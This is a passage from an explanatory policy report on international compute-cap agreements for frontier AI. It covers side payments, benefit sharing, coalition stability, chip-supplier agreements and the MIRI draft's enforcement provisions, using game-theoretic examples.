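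The upper limit of 40 assumes that A and B get nothing without C. If a cap without C were worth 25 to them, C's signature would add only 15, so they would pay at most 15. C would want at least 11 because, as before, it would gain 3 by staying out. If the cap without C were worth 30 to them, they would pay at most 10 and C would refuse. C's refusal would not reduce the three states' total gain, which would be 33 if C stayed out and 32 if it signed.

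Payments could also settle the dispute over whether to choose a freeze or a common ceiling. In the invented figures for the United States and China, both governments expected either design to cut the risk by 6 points, but each design left one of them worse off.

| Design | United States before payment | China before payment | Payment that satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | +3 | −1 | The United States pays China 1 to 3 |
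| Common ceiling | −2 | +4 | China pays the United States 2 to 4 |

### When only C knows what it would lose

C knows more than A and B about its own plans for AI and how much its government values them. Suppose C would lose either 8 or 20 by joining, and only C knows which. A and B still gain 40 between them if C joins and nothing if it refuses. They can make C one final offer.

If they offer 20, C accepts in either case and they keep 20. If they offer 8, C accepts only if its loss is 8, and then they keep 32. Let *p* be the probability that the loss is 20. The lower offer is better for A and B when:

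32 × (1 − *p*) > 20, so *p* < 0.375

At *p* = 0.3, for example, the lower offer is worth 22.4 to them on average. They make it, and there is a 30% chance that C refuses. The treaty then fails, even though it would have given the three states a total gain of 20.

C cannot solve this by telling the truth, because a state that would lose 8 also has a reason to claim 20: it would gain 12 if A and B believed it. A and B may also find it hard to stick to a final offer. Once C has refused 8, they have reason to think its loss is 20, and paying 20 would still leave them with 20. But if C's loss is only 8, it can foresee the better offer and refuse the first one too. If there is a one in two chance that the talks collapse between the two offers, C would expect to gain 6 by waiting, so the first offer would have to be 14. A and B would then get 21.2 on average, a little less than if C had believed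 that 8 was final.

Independent evidence about costs would help in setting payments. The Montreal Protocol's fund paid for specific costs that governments had agreed on. Auditors could similarly estimate the cost of a state's idle chips, but not the value of the growth or military strength its leaders had hoped to gain from better models.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a more general result in 1983. In their setting, a buyer and a seller each know what an object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and either might value it more. No bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more if both take part voluntarily, both pursue their own interests and nobody else subsidises the deal. In the treaty case, C is the seller and the object is its freedom to train large models.

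The three-state example is easier than theirs, because A and B have no secrets and their gain exceeds C's loss in either case. An offer of 20 would always produce a treaty, and A and B risk failure only because they want to pay less. In real negotiations, both sides hide what a deal is worth to them. If A and B's gain and C's loss could each be anything from 0 to 40, with every value equally likely, the best possible procedure would produce a treaty only when the gain exceeded the loss by at least 10. About 44% of the worthwhile treaties would fail, but these would be the ones with the smallest net benefit, so the states would still get about 84% of the possible benefit.

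### What could a frontier state offer?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides the ways to share AI's benefits into three groups. A frontier state could share the resources for developing AI (such as chips, data and training methods), access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn. Much of the paper is about helping poorer countries, and winning support for international safety rules is only one of the reasons it gives for sharing.

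Justen (2024) argues in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that the United States could share the benefits of AI to draw other states into a coalition for safe AI development. It could also offer them to rivals that agreed to stop their riskiest work, which would secure the American lead and give American developers time to be careful. Justen cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent, since American aid to Western Europe after the Second World War also strengthened American alliances and created markets for American goods.

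The table compares six possible offers.

| Offer | Can the payer withdraw it? | Does it spread dangerous capability? | Is it credible once the payer is far ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Only future instalments | Little, unless it buys chips | Only if paid in advance |
| Share of AI revenue | Usually, through its own laws | Little | Weak |
| Chips | Not after delivery, though rented computing can stop at once | Yes, if the recipient can train in secret | Good for delivered chips, weak for future supply |
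| Supervised access to models | Yes, at once | Some, through misuse | Weak |
| Safety technology | No | Usually little | Good, once the recipient has it |
| Share in a joint project | Depends on who controls the computers and models | A lot, if members can copy the models | Better if members can block decisions |

A recipient has a reason to keep its promise if the payer can withdraw the benefit, but it also has reason to worry that the payer will withdraw it anyway. Paying money in advance avoids that worry, but the recipient could then take the money and resume training.

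Supervised access gives the provider the most control. The recipient sends requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers, and the provider can monitor the requests or cut off access. Justen suggests further precautions, such as offering models one to three generations old, limiting them to fields like medicine, or slowing them down. Each precaution makes the offer less valuable.

Giving C access can cost less than paying it directly. If access is worth 8 to C but costs A only 2 to provide, A and B keep 38 of their 40, instead of the 32 they would keep after paying C 8. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that benefit sharing could also appeal to frontier states that want a larger share of the world market. But access counts as a payment only if it goes beyond what C could otherwise get, and C might have bought the same access anyway or used a free model. Dennis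 and colleagues observe that most of the world could already download models near the frontier when they wrote.

Some countries could not make much use of shared access to AI. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. Governments there might prefer money for electricity and networks. Money is also more flexible, so a state may value it more than AI services that cost the payer the same amount.

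Chips are harder to offer safely because they can train new models as well as run existing ones. Under a compute cap, the supplier would probably want them kept in inspected data centres. This would suit a country that wants to run AI services, but not one that objects to the cap mainly because of the inspections.

Safety technology is the least risky kind to share. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some safety advances give little competitive advantage, and rivals can share them much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. But these advances are also a poor bargaining chip. If C's use of a safety method would make A safer, A would want C to have it even if C refused the cap, so a threat to withhold it would not be very believable.

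### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out of the race

Regular payments may also stop working if the leader keeps advancing. Stafford and Trager examine this in a model of two states, a leader and a follower, in which each round has three steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research. Research has a cost and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states.
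2. Any discovery may turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner benefits in every later round and the loser suffers a continuing loss.
3. The state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to share.

Ordinary discoveries are also valuable. If both states have the same discovery, they split its value equally, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets all of its value.

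In the agreement that Stafford and Trager propose, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both return to racing permanently. If the agreement holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both also face fewer accidents, because only the leader is experimenting.

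The size of the gap between the leader and the follower can decide whether they agree. In one example with high stakes, the agreement works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the follower would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. When they reduced the loss from coming second for both sides, the leader refused at every gap because it had less to fear from a race.

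The Goldilocks effect appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the follower would keep researching however far behind it was. If they are worth less, a large gap prevents a race, because a distant follower either accepts the agreement or gives up. If they are worth much more, no gap prevents a race.

Stafford and Trager then let the leader give the follower money instead of discoveries. The follower now stands still while the leader advances, so the follower becomes less of a threat and the leader is willing to pay less. Eventually the follower may be too far behind to race, and the payments stop. A follower that sees this coming will start racing while it still has a chance. A leader that expects the follower to do so will stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning neither side makes the agreement at all. Sharing discoveries avoids the problem because the follower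 never falls further behind and can always threaten to race again.

When ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off, sharing works and payments fail. Quick discoveries let the follower predict when the payments will end, and the long wait for transformative AI gives it many rounds to benefit from sharing. When discoveries come slowly, payments can last long enough to be worth accepting, and in some cases only payments work. Stafford and Trager also find that sharing can succeed even if one side cannot monitor the other, though in fewer cases if the follower's research is hidden.

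This is encouraging for agreements in general, but the model's bargain differs from a compute cap because only the follower stops, while the leader continues to transformative AI. China would be accepting certain defeat in return for older technology, and the game ends at the point where China would most need the United States to keep its word. The timing condition may also fail. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive by 2030 without an agreement, leaving little time for sharing to produce benefits.

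If a cap stopped both countries, the leader would not pull further ahead through research, so payments would not unravel for this reason. In Gan's example of a pause, the follower becomes more of a threat as its compute grows, so it might demand larger payments as the pause continues.

### Promises once the leader has won

Giving the loser a share of the winner's gains could make losing less frightening. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every state equally. Once the race is under way, each state expects its rival to deploy advanced AI even if it waits. It therefore expects the same danger whether it comes first or second, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision. The decision depends instead on the difference between winning and losing, which sharing the prize reduces. If the winner gets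 100 and the loser gets nothing, the difference is 100, but it falls to 40 if the winner must give the loser 30.

But the loser has to believe that the winner will pay. Tan assumes that the winner would dominate its rival militarily and economically, so it is hard to see who could make the winner pay the 30.

Justen discusses several ways to make promises more believable, including a record of keeping earlier ones, small reversible steps, and deposits that a state forfeits if it breaks the agreement. These work only while the promising state has something to lose. If other states believe that advanced AI will soon let the United States break its promises with little consequence, they may reject a deal they would otherwise want. Justen therefore doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop its most advanced AI work. The United States might also have to share power, for example by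 giving China a veto over the use of the most capable US models.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a more detailed plan for sharing both money and control through a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders would together hold 15%, and investors could buy 23%. The remaining 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, half split equally and half by population. These countries would also get cheap, restricted access to the project's models.

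If 150 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would own about 0.083% of the project. That share would be worth roughly $830 million a year if the project paid out $1 trillion in annual profit. This might be very attractive to a state with no AI industry but far too little for France.

To stop the United States from taking over, every founder would have a switch that could shut down the project's data centres. The models would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock a model. These safeguards could in principle protect other kinds of agreement too. But China would not be a founder, so it would have no switch, and half the computing power would be in the United States. The plan would also fund larger training runs than companies would otherwise carry out, which is the opposite of what a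 cap would do. Its author calls it a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

A leading state may also hesitate to make it easier for others to hold it to commitments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) supports ways for a powerful AI state to commit to respecting other countries' sovereignty, but notes that others might use the same methods to press for less reasonable commitments.

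### Would payments reward threats?

Justen warns that countries hoping for payments might speed up their AI programmes to gain bargaining power. Suppose A and B pay 8 to every state that gives up a frontier programme. If another state can start a convincing programme for 3, it makes a profit of 5 by starting one and then giving it up. Paying C and four such states would use up the whole gain of 40.

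A and B could refuse to pay for any programme that began after a certain date. Newcomers could then no longer profit from starting one, but the states that took risks early would still be rewarded, while those that held back would get nothing. Forethought's 10% share is better here because it would go to any country that agreed not to train frontier models, presumably including those that never had. It would also cost more, since most of the recipients would not have trained such models anyway.

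### Would a legislature pay a rival?

The US government has so far spent little on sharing AI. Dennis and colleagues mention a US pledge of $100 million for AI in developing countries, about 3% of the price of one cluster of 100,000 H100s. The record of foreign aid gives little reason to expect much more, since in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income.

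Companies could pay instead. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, they would promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Companies give up little by promising this while such profits seem remote, but investors may resist it later. OpenAI began with a limit on investors' returns, and Dennis and colleagues cite reports that the company was planning to drop the limit to attract investment.

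Paying China would be harder than paying a poor country. Under a freeze, Congress would have to send money to the country it regards as its main competitor, and the payment would help most when AI mattered most to national power. Under a common ceiling, China would have to pay the richer United States to give up its lead, much as some climate proposals would have poor states pay rich ones. Neither public is likely to welcome such payments, even if both countries would gain.

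Concessions that do not appear in a budget might be easier to offer. A president can allow more chip exports without asking Congress for money, and NVIDIA would profit from the sales. But chips would help a rival train forbidden models more than cash would, so a looser export rule would make sense as a concession only if inspectors could see where the chips went.

### Dependence on the provider

A country that gives up its own AI industry in return for foreign models may come to rely on them for hospitals, schools and other public services. The provider could later threaten to cut off access over an unrelated dispute. Dennis and colleagues point out that a state that had planned around such benefits could be worse off when they stopped than if it had never received them. Contracts might also require the country to use the provider's cloud services or forbid it to develop competing models.

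Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* applies this objection to the strategic case for sharing. If the United States shares AI to strengthen its own position, power may become even more concentrated in Washington and Beijing, and most other countries will gain little ability to develop AI or bargain. They might still sign, because a government with no realistic prospect of a frontier industry might accept some dependence in return for better services, particularly if it already relies on foreign technology.

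A recipient's benefits would be more secure if it had several suppliers, owned data centres, or kept copies of models that run without the provider's permission. But the more secure those benefits are, the less the provider can do if the recipient breaks the cap, and copied models are also easier to misuse.

Exchanging benefits for restraint in small steps would limit what either side could lose. Suppose C's loss of 20 is spread evenly over ten years, and A and B pay C 2.2 at the end of each year. If they stop paying, C has lost at most 2 since the last payment and can start training again. This protects C only if it can leave the agreement with its large chip clusters intact, which the MIRI draft would not allow.

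## How many states must join, and what can be done about those that refuse?

Payments can win over a state that would lose from a compute cap. But even a state that would gain may prefer to stay out, because it gets much of the added safety whether or not it restricts its own developers. Economists call this free-riding, and it limits how many states will join a treaty.

### Why voluntary coalitions tend to be small

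*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, by the economist Scott Barrett, examines treaties that no country has to join and any member can leave. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett took his test of stability from work on business cartels. A treaty is stable if no member wants to leave, no outsider wants to join, and the members do better than they would with no cooperation.

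Imagine ten identical states that can each take a step to reduce a shared danger. The step costs the state that takes it 10 and gives every state, including that one, a benefit of 4. No state will act alone, because it would pay 10 to gain 4. If *k* states form a coalition and act, each member gets 4*k* − 10 and each outsider gets 4*k*.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
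| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 9 | 26 | 36 |
| 10 | 30 | – |

The only stable coalition has three members. If one of them left, the other two would lose 2 each by carrying on, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 2. A fourth state has no reason to join, because it gets 12 outside and would get 6 inside. Larger coalitions shrink because each member does better by leaving. In a coalition of nine, for example, a member gets 26 but would get 32 if it left, because the other eight would carry on. With three members, the ten states gain 90 in total, compared with 300 if all of them acted.

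The three members stay only because each expects the other two to stop acting if it leaves. If the other two had promised to act regardless, a member could leave, save 10 and lose only 4. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes a milder form, in which a coalition does more when a state joins and less when one leaves, even though doing less also hurts the remaining members.

The stable size in this example is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up (10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so three). If each state's step gave every state a benefit of only 1.1, all ten would have to act before anyone gained, so all ten would join, but each would gain just 1. In many models, the coalition is large only when cooperation achieves little. Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that economists reached this consensus by studying particular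 formulas for costs and benefits, so it may not hold in general.

It is also hard to reconcile with the treaties that exist. The economist Bård Harstad reports in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average environmental treaty has 25 members and that more than three quarters have over five. Some of these treaties probably require little, as the Paris Agreement does. Harstad's own explanation is that climate treaties limit emissions but not investment in clean technology. A country that invests heavily can expect a stricter limit at the next negotiation, so it invests less when that negotiation is near. If a state stays out, the others sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return, and investment falls. The lower investment also hurts the state that stayed out, which gives it a reason to join.

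States also deal with each other repeatedly, so all ten could threaten to stop cooperating for good if any one of them cheated. If they carried out the threat, the cheater would gain 6 once and lose 30 in every later period. But after one state cheated, the other nine would each get 26 by continuing to cooperate and nothing by stopping. They would want to forgive the cheater or continue without it, so the threat would do little to deter a state that foresees this.

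### Penalties and minimum participation

A state that joins gives up 10 and gains 4, so it loses 6 unless its decision determines whether the others act. With a penalty of 6 for staying out, a state does equally well either way, and with any larger penalty it does better by joining. All ten states then join, each gets 30, and none incurs the penalty.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) applies this idea to carbon emissions. In his model, coalitions without penalties are stable only if they cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties on outsiders can produce a large, stable coalition. *A Climate Club Approach to International Agreements* (2015), which reproduces part of the study, describes the penalty as a uniform percentage tariff on everything the club imports from outsiders. A fairly low tariff is enough for high participation if the club's target carbon price is at most $50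 a ton, but the penalty has to increase as the club demands more of its members.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) are more cautious in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. They find that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, a coordination game, in which a state's best choice depends on what it expects others to do.

To see why, suppose that each member in the ten-state example can impose a loss of 1 on an outsider, so the penalty grows with membership. With three members, a fourth state would get 9 by staying out and 6 by joining, so it refuses. With seven members, an eighth would get 21 by staying out and 22 by joining, so it joins. The tipping point is six members. Coalitions of three and ten are both stable, so the states could remain stuck at three even though all of them would prefer ten.

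A minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only after enough states have ratified it, can protect states that ratify early. If the treaty needs seven ratifications, a state can ratify early without the risk of ending up in a coalition too small to put pressure on anyone. The Montreal Protocol's threshold gave early members similar protection. Harstad suggests that likely members might also get a larger coalition by announcing a target size.

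A ratification threshold is believable only if the states that have ratified would prefer no treaty to a smaller one. If states believed it, a clause requiring all ten to ratify would be even better, since each would have to choose between 30 and nothing. But if nine ratified and the tenth refused, the nine could gain 26 each by dropping the clause, and the tenth would get 36 without a penalty.

A compute cap probably needs both the United States and China, because neither would want to stop while the other continued. A clause requiring both to ratify before the agreement takes effect would therefore be more useful than Miotti's rule that any two ratifications are enough. However, either country could then block the agreement for everyone else by not ratifying. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force because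 some of them have not ratified.

Penalties have a credibility problem too. If excluding the tenth state costs each of the nine members 1 in lost trade, they will accept that loss to make it join, because each would then gain 4. If the state is never going to join, excluding it only costs the members money, and they have a reason to stop. A refusal to sell AI chips is more believable than a general tariff because it protects the members even if the outsider never gives in. It still costs the members sales, and a large outsider can retaliate.

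### Which states matter most for a compute cap?

In the ten-state example, every state's contribution is worth the same. In frontier AI, however, most states would contribute almost nothing by capping their own training, while one capable state could undo the efforts of all the rest. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says of its own proposal that if one incautious project outside the agreement went too far, it would cancel out everyone else's sacrifice.

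Suppose only three of the ten states can train frontier models, accepting a cap imposes a loss of 10 on each of them, and every state gets a benefit of 40 only if all three accept. Each capable state then gets a net 30 by joining the other two and nothing by refusing. It cannot free-ride, because its refusal would eliminate the benefit, so a coalition of three is stable and achieves the whole gain.

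But if one of the three states doubts the danger and values the added safety at only 5, it would lose 5 by joining. It would therefore refuse, and the other two would get nothing for their restraint. To persuade it to join, they would need to offer a payment of 5 or threaten a penalty of the same size. A state that expected to gain more than 30 by being the only one still training would also refuse. The main obstacles to a compute cap are therefore likely to be disagreement about the danger and the temptation to win, more than the free-riding that troubles climate treaties.

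Scher and colleagues estimate that a cap accepted by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. They expect an American pause alone to last only six months, but think solving the safety problems could take decades.

| States | What the cap needs from them | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
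| United States and China | Limits on their own developers | The cap fails |
| Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Control over sales of chips, memory and chip-making machines | Outsiders can keep buying |
| Other states with many AI chips | Inspection of their data centres | They can train or host forbidden models |
| Everyone else | Help in finding hidden projects | Members have more countries to watch |

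A government can cooperate with an agreement without signing it. Taiwan might need to do this, since China would probably object if Taiwan joined as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it allows international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

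Members have to pay for monitoring even harmless outsiders, to check that nobody is training a forbidden model there. If monitoring each outsider in the original ten-state example costs 1 and the members share the bill, a coalition of three has to pay 7, or about 2.3 each. That is more than the 2 each gains, so the treaty is worthwhile only if at least four states join. As more states join, there are fewer outsiders to monitor and more members to share the cost. The MIRI team therefore wants large economies to pay most of the early cost.

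One way to use this difference between states is to form a club with two tiers. In Iverson's (2024) *Tiered Climate Clubs*, countries in the second tier must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. The first tier has more reason to cut emissions because its efforts force others to follow. In the model, the stable first tier includes only the United States and the European Union, but worldwide cuts are four and a half times larger than without coordination. Something similar could work for AI if the United States and China accepted a strict cap and most other states only had to refuse to host large training runs.

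### The MIRI draft's rules for outsiders

The MIRI draft also begins with a small core, but it applies the same limits to every member and is meant to prevent non-members from building frontier AI at all. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* distinguishes between the incentives a treaty needs to get states to join, remain and comply. The draft uses access to chips for all three. Members may own large clusters under inspection, a state that leaves must give them up, and a member that breaks the rules may lose them.

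For non-members, the restrictions would go beyond the ban on AI chips:

- Members could not normally sell them the machines that make AI chips.
- Members would need permission to sell them any other advanced chip, which the draft defines as one made with 28-nanometre or newer technology.
- Members would have to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop dangerous AI work in non-member states.

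The rule on other chips is meant to stop a country from building an AI industry out of ordinary parts. It could also give the two leading governments influence over a non-member's supply of phones, computers and cars, which would give countries a much stronger reason to join. A non-member could still rent computing power in a member state under supervision, though the commentary mentions banning that too if necessary.

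The MIRI team would add a ban on importing AI services from non-members, so that companies in those countries could not undercut companies that follow the rules. It would also try to stop researchers from moving abroad to continue forbidden work. Members would make it illegal for their people and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help such work anywhere, and would pay for former AI developers to move into safer research.

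If a state still seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publicly explain its target and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. These rules would apply to members, former members and states that never joined.

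The draft defines the offence very broadly. It treats unauthorised AI development that exceeds its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the purpose. A non-member that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 for its hospitals would exceed the training cap about fourfold and might become a target. Members can exempt medical systems and other safe uses, but a non-member would have no say in that decision.

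### An agreement among chip suppliers

A coalition could instead start with the countries that make the chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state whose regulation of frontier AI failed an international agency's checks. A state that later passed could buy chips again.

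Only five suppliers would have to take part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Advanced chips also go out of date quickly, so a buyer cannot simply stockpile them and then ignore the agreement.

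He suggests building it in four steps:

1. Give advanced chips unique identities and record who owns them. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
2. Make each owner responsible for passing chips on lawfully, and check the records at random.
3. Add security features to new chips. For example, a supplier could send a chip a coded message and estimate its location from how long it takes to answer.
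4. Withhold chips from states that do not meet the agency's standards.

The first three steps would help existing export controls even if the fourth never happened. The suppliers would also have a selfish reason to continue, because a country that offered cheap, unregulated computing (a "compute haven") would compete with their own companies. Belfield's restrictions are also much narrower than MIRI's, covering under 1% of all high-end chips.

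However, the Secure Chips Agreement would support domestic regulation, such as safety tests before large training runs, and would not itself impose a cap. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, so he would use the chip supply to put pressure on China, the most important outsider. US export controls have done this since 2022, yet CAISI estimates that China is still only about eight months behind. The agreement could stop third countries from becoming compute havens, but a strict cap would still need China's consent.

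### Could middle powers begin?

If the United States and China both refuse to start an agreement, other countries could try to form a coalition without them. Capping its members' AI training would hardly reduce the danger, so the coalition would have to change what the two leading states do.

The strongest candidates are the four suppliers other than the United States. Together they could, in principle, withhold new chips and chip-making machines from both frontier states. In the earlier table of invented figures, the United States would give up 8 under a common ceiling and gain 6 if it expected the ceiling to cut the risk by 6 points, so a penalty of just over 2 for refusing would change its decision. If it expected a cut of only 1 point, the penalty would have to exceed 7.

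These suppliers seem unlikely to impose a penalty of either size today. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and their companies would lose their largest customers. Existing data centres could keep running for years while both frontier states hurried to make their own chips. The suppliers would also have to act together, since any one of them could profit by selling what the others withheld.

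A conditional promise would be safer. Middle powers could agree on a text, train inspectors and commit to joining as soon as the United States and China ratified. This would demand little of them, and the two leading states would know in advance that most other countries would not take over the forbidden work. The promise would not persuade either state to accept a cap it considered a mistake.

### Would force make refusal impossible?

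The threat of force is the most controversial part of the MIRI draft. Suppose an outsider's project would raise the probability of a global catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and an attack would certainly stop it but might start an equally bad war. The attack would reduce the overall danger only if the chance of such a war were below 5%.

The threat of force might work against a small country with few allies, but seven states besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons. One of them, France, also has a company that trains its own large models. A threat to bomb data centres in France would be hard to believe, and carrying it out could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Force is therefore least useful against some of the states best able to resist other penalties.

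Scher and colleagues answer that countries already act against weapons programmes they fear, with or without a treaty. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, which the United States and Israel reportedly carried out, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran in 2025. They think explicit rules would make deterrence clearer and misuse less likely. They also expect members to use force only once world leaders have understood the danger, when fewer governments would want to continue developing frontier AI.

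The rules would help if governments followed them, but a single member could attack on its own judgement, and the executive council would review the attack only afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. A non-member would not have accepted any of these rules, and the draft's broad view of self-defence would not bind it.

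The nuclear precedents also offer limited reassurance. The MIRI team mentions North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat states that seek dangerous technology, but sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. A nuclear agreement can still do a lot of good after one such failure, but MIRI says an agreement on superintelligence must not allow any. The team also warns that members might abandon the agreement and join the race themselves if they stopped believing they could halt an outsider's project.

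### Chips and research outside the coalition

Members would need force less often if outsiders had no useful chips. The MIRI team thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make the best AI hardware. That is plausible, since even China has struggled to reproduce the chip supply chain. But in Belfield's version, China, which has the most advanced alternative chip industry, would probably be outside.

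Chips that outsiders already own are a harder problem. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, 1,000 H100s would reach the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. The chips would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 such chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. So an outsider might be able to exceed the cap in secret. At the same speed, however, it would need 16 years to match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

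Better algorithms could shorten that time. If they cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, after four years the same 1,000 chips could produce a model as capable as Grok 4 in about ten weeks. The MIRI team replies that old chips wear out and go out of date. But to cancel a threefold annual improvement, an outsider would have to lose two thirds of its computing power every year, and AI chips usually last longer than that.

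The team's better reply is that progress in algorithms would slow. Most of the leading researchers work in countries that would be members, where the agreement would forbid research on algorithms, and an outsider with few chips would have trouble testing new ideas. The team expects such a state to need many years of research to make up for its lack of chips. Nobody has seen how fast algorithms would improve under a ban, so this is one of the more uncertain parts of the case for going ahead without every state.

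Belfield acknowledges that his agreement would encourage smuggling, more efficient algorithms and independent chip-making. He answers that existing export controls already encourage all three, and that most assessments found the smuggling fairly small when he wrote in 2024. That is a reasonable defence of adding his agreement to those controls, but weaker support for a strict cap, under which a few thousand smuggled chips could matter.

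### States without a seat

Under the MIRI draft, most members would have very little power. They could propose amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join some of the executive council's discussions if invited. Only the council could approve an amendment, which would apply to all members. A member that disliked the new terms could leave, but only by giving up its large chip clusters.

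A government that thinks its people are in danger from American and Chinese AI could reasonably want more than this. India or Brazil would help enforce a limit that two other governments could raise or lower, and would have no vote on whether those governments had broken it. The draft does make the council's members pay the regular budget, which lowers the price of joining but ties the inspectors' funding to the two states they most need to inspect.

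Scher and colleagues argue that the small council reflects who holds power over AI now, and that having fewer decision-makers would let the agreement respond more quickly to new technology. The council could grow, and they expect states with significant power or special influence over AI to seek seats. They leave its final membership to negotiation.

A larger council would probably make the agreement easier for other states to accept, but the council would find it harder to act. If every member kept a veto, any one of ten members could block an inspection. The council could avoid this by giving new members a vote without a veto on most questions, or by letting several regions share seats. Either change would give the United States and China less control, so they would have to decide how much to give up for wider cooperation.

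Belfield expects countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to complain that his agreement is as unequal as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He replies that countries already live under American export controls, which both US parties support, and that his agreement would at least offer a path to regaining access. He makes the same argument about China.

The agreement could therefore leave some of the states it restricts better off than they are now. Whether they would see it that way depends partly on who judges compliance. A government could plan around the rules if the agency applied published standards and readmitted states that met them. But if the suppliers could keep refusing for political reasons, that government would be safer looking for chips elsewhere.

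## Would a weaker or temporary agreement win more states, and would it be enough?

A government that would refuse a strict compute cap might sign a less demanding agreement. Negotiators could drop some duties, postpone them until there are signs of danger, set an end date, or let members leave easily. Each of these changes makes an agreement easier to accept, but may also make it less useful.

### Wide membership or demanding duties

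A treaty can have high compliance and still achieve little. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states obey most treaties because most treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway. The paper defines a treaty's "depth" as the change in behaviour it requires. A deep treaty gives its members more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger penalties. A compute cap of 10^27 FLOP per training run would probably have almost perfect compliance at first, because no publicly known run has exceeded that amount, but it would have no depth until developers wanted larger runs.

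If every member must accept the same duty, a treaty that demands more will usually have fewer members. Suppose five states would accept cuts in some dangerous activity of at most 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units. All five would accept a treaty requiring a cut of 10 units, but only one would accept a treaty requiring 50.

| Cut required of every member | States that join | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 |
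| 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 30 | 3 | 90 |
| 40 | 2 | 80 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

The best common duty is 30, and two of the five states stay out. If the treaty can set a different duty for each state, all five join and the total cut is 150. Michael Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) argues that the trade-off between how many states join and how much each must do comes from requiring the same policy of everyone. When duties can differ, a reluctant state can join without weakening what the others have to do.

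Gilligan's solution works less well for a compute cap than for the treaty in the table. The state that would accept 50 has a reason to claim its limit is 10. Cuts in AI also don't simply add up, because one developer above the cap could create the danger that everyone else was avoiding. And if the United States and China had different caps, one would gain on the other. Different duties are more useful for other states, most of which could join by refusing to host large training runs.

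### Fewer duties

A weaker agreement passes the break-even test more easily. In the earlier example, a government lost 5 under a strict cap, so the cap had to cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. The government might lose only 0.2 under a duty to report large training runs, which would be worthwhile if it cut the probability by more than 0.2 points. Even a government that puts the total probability of catastrophe at 2% could accept such a duty.

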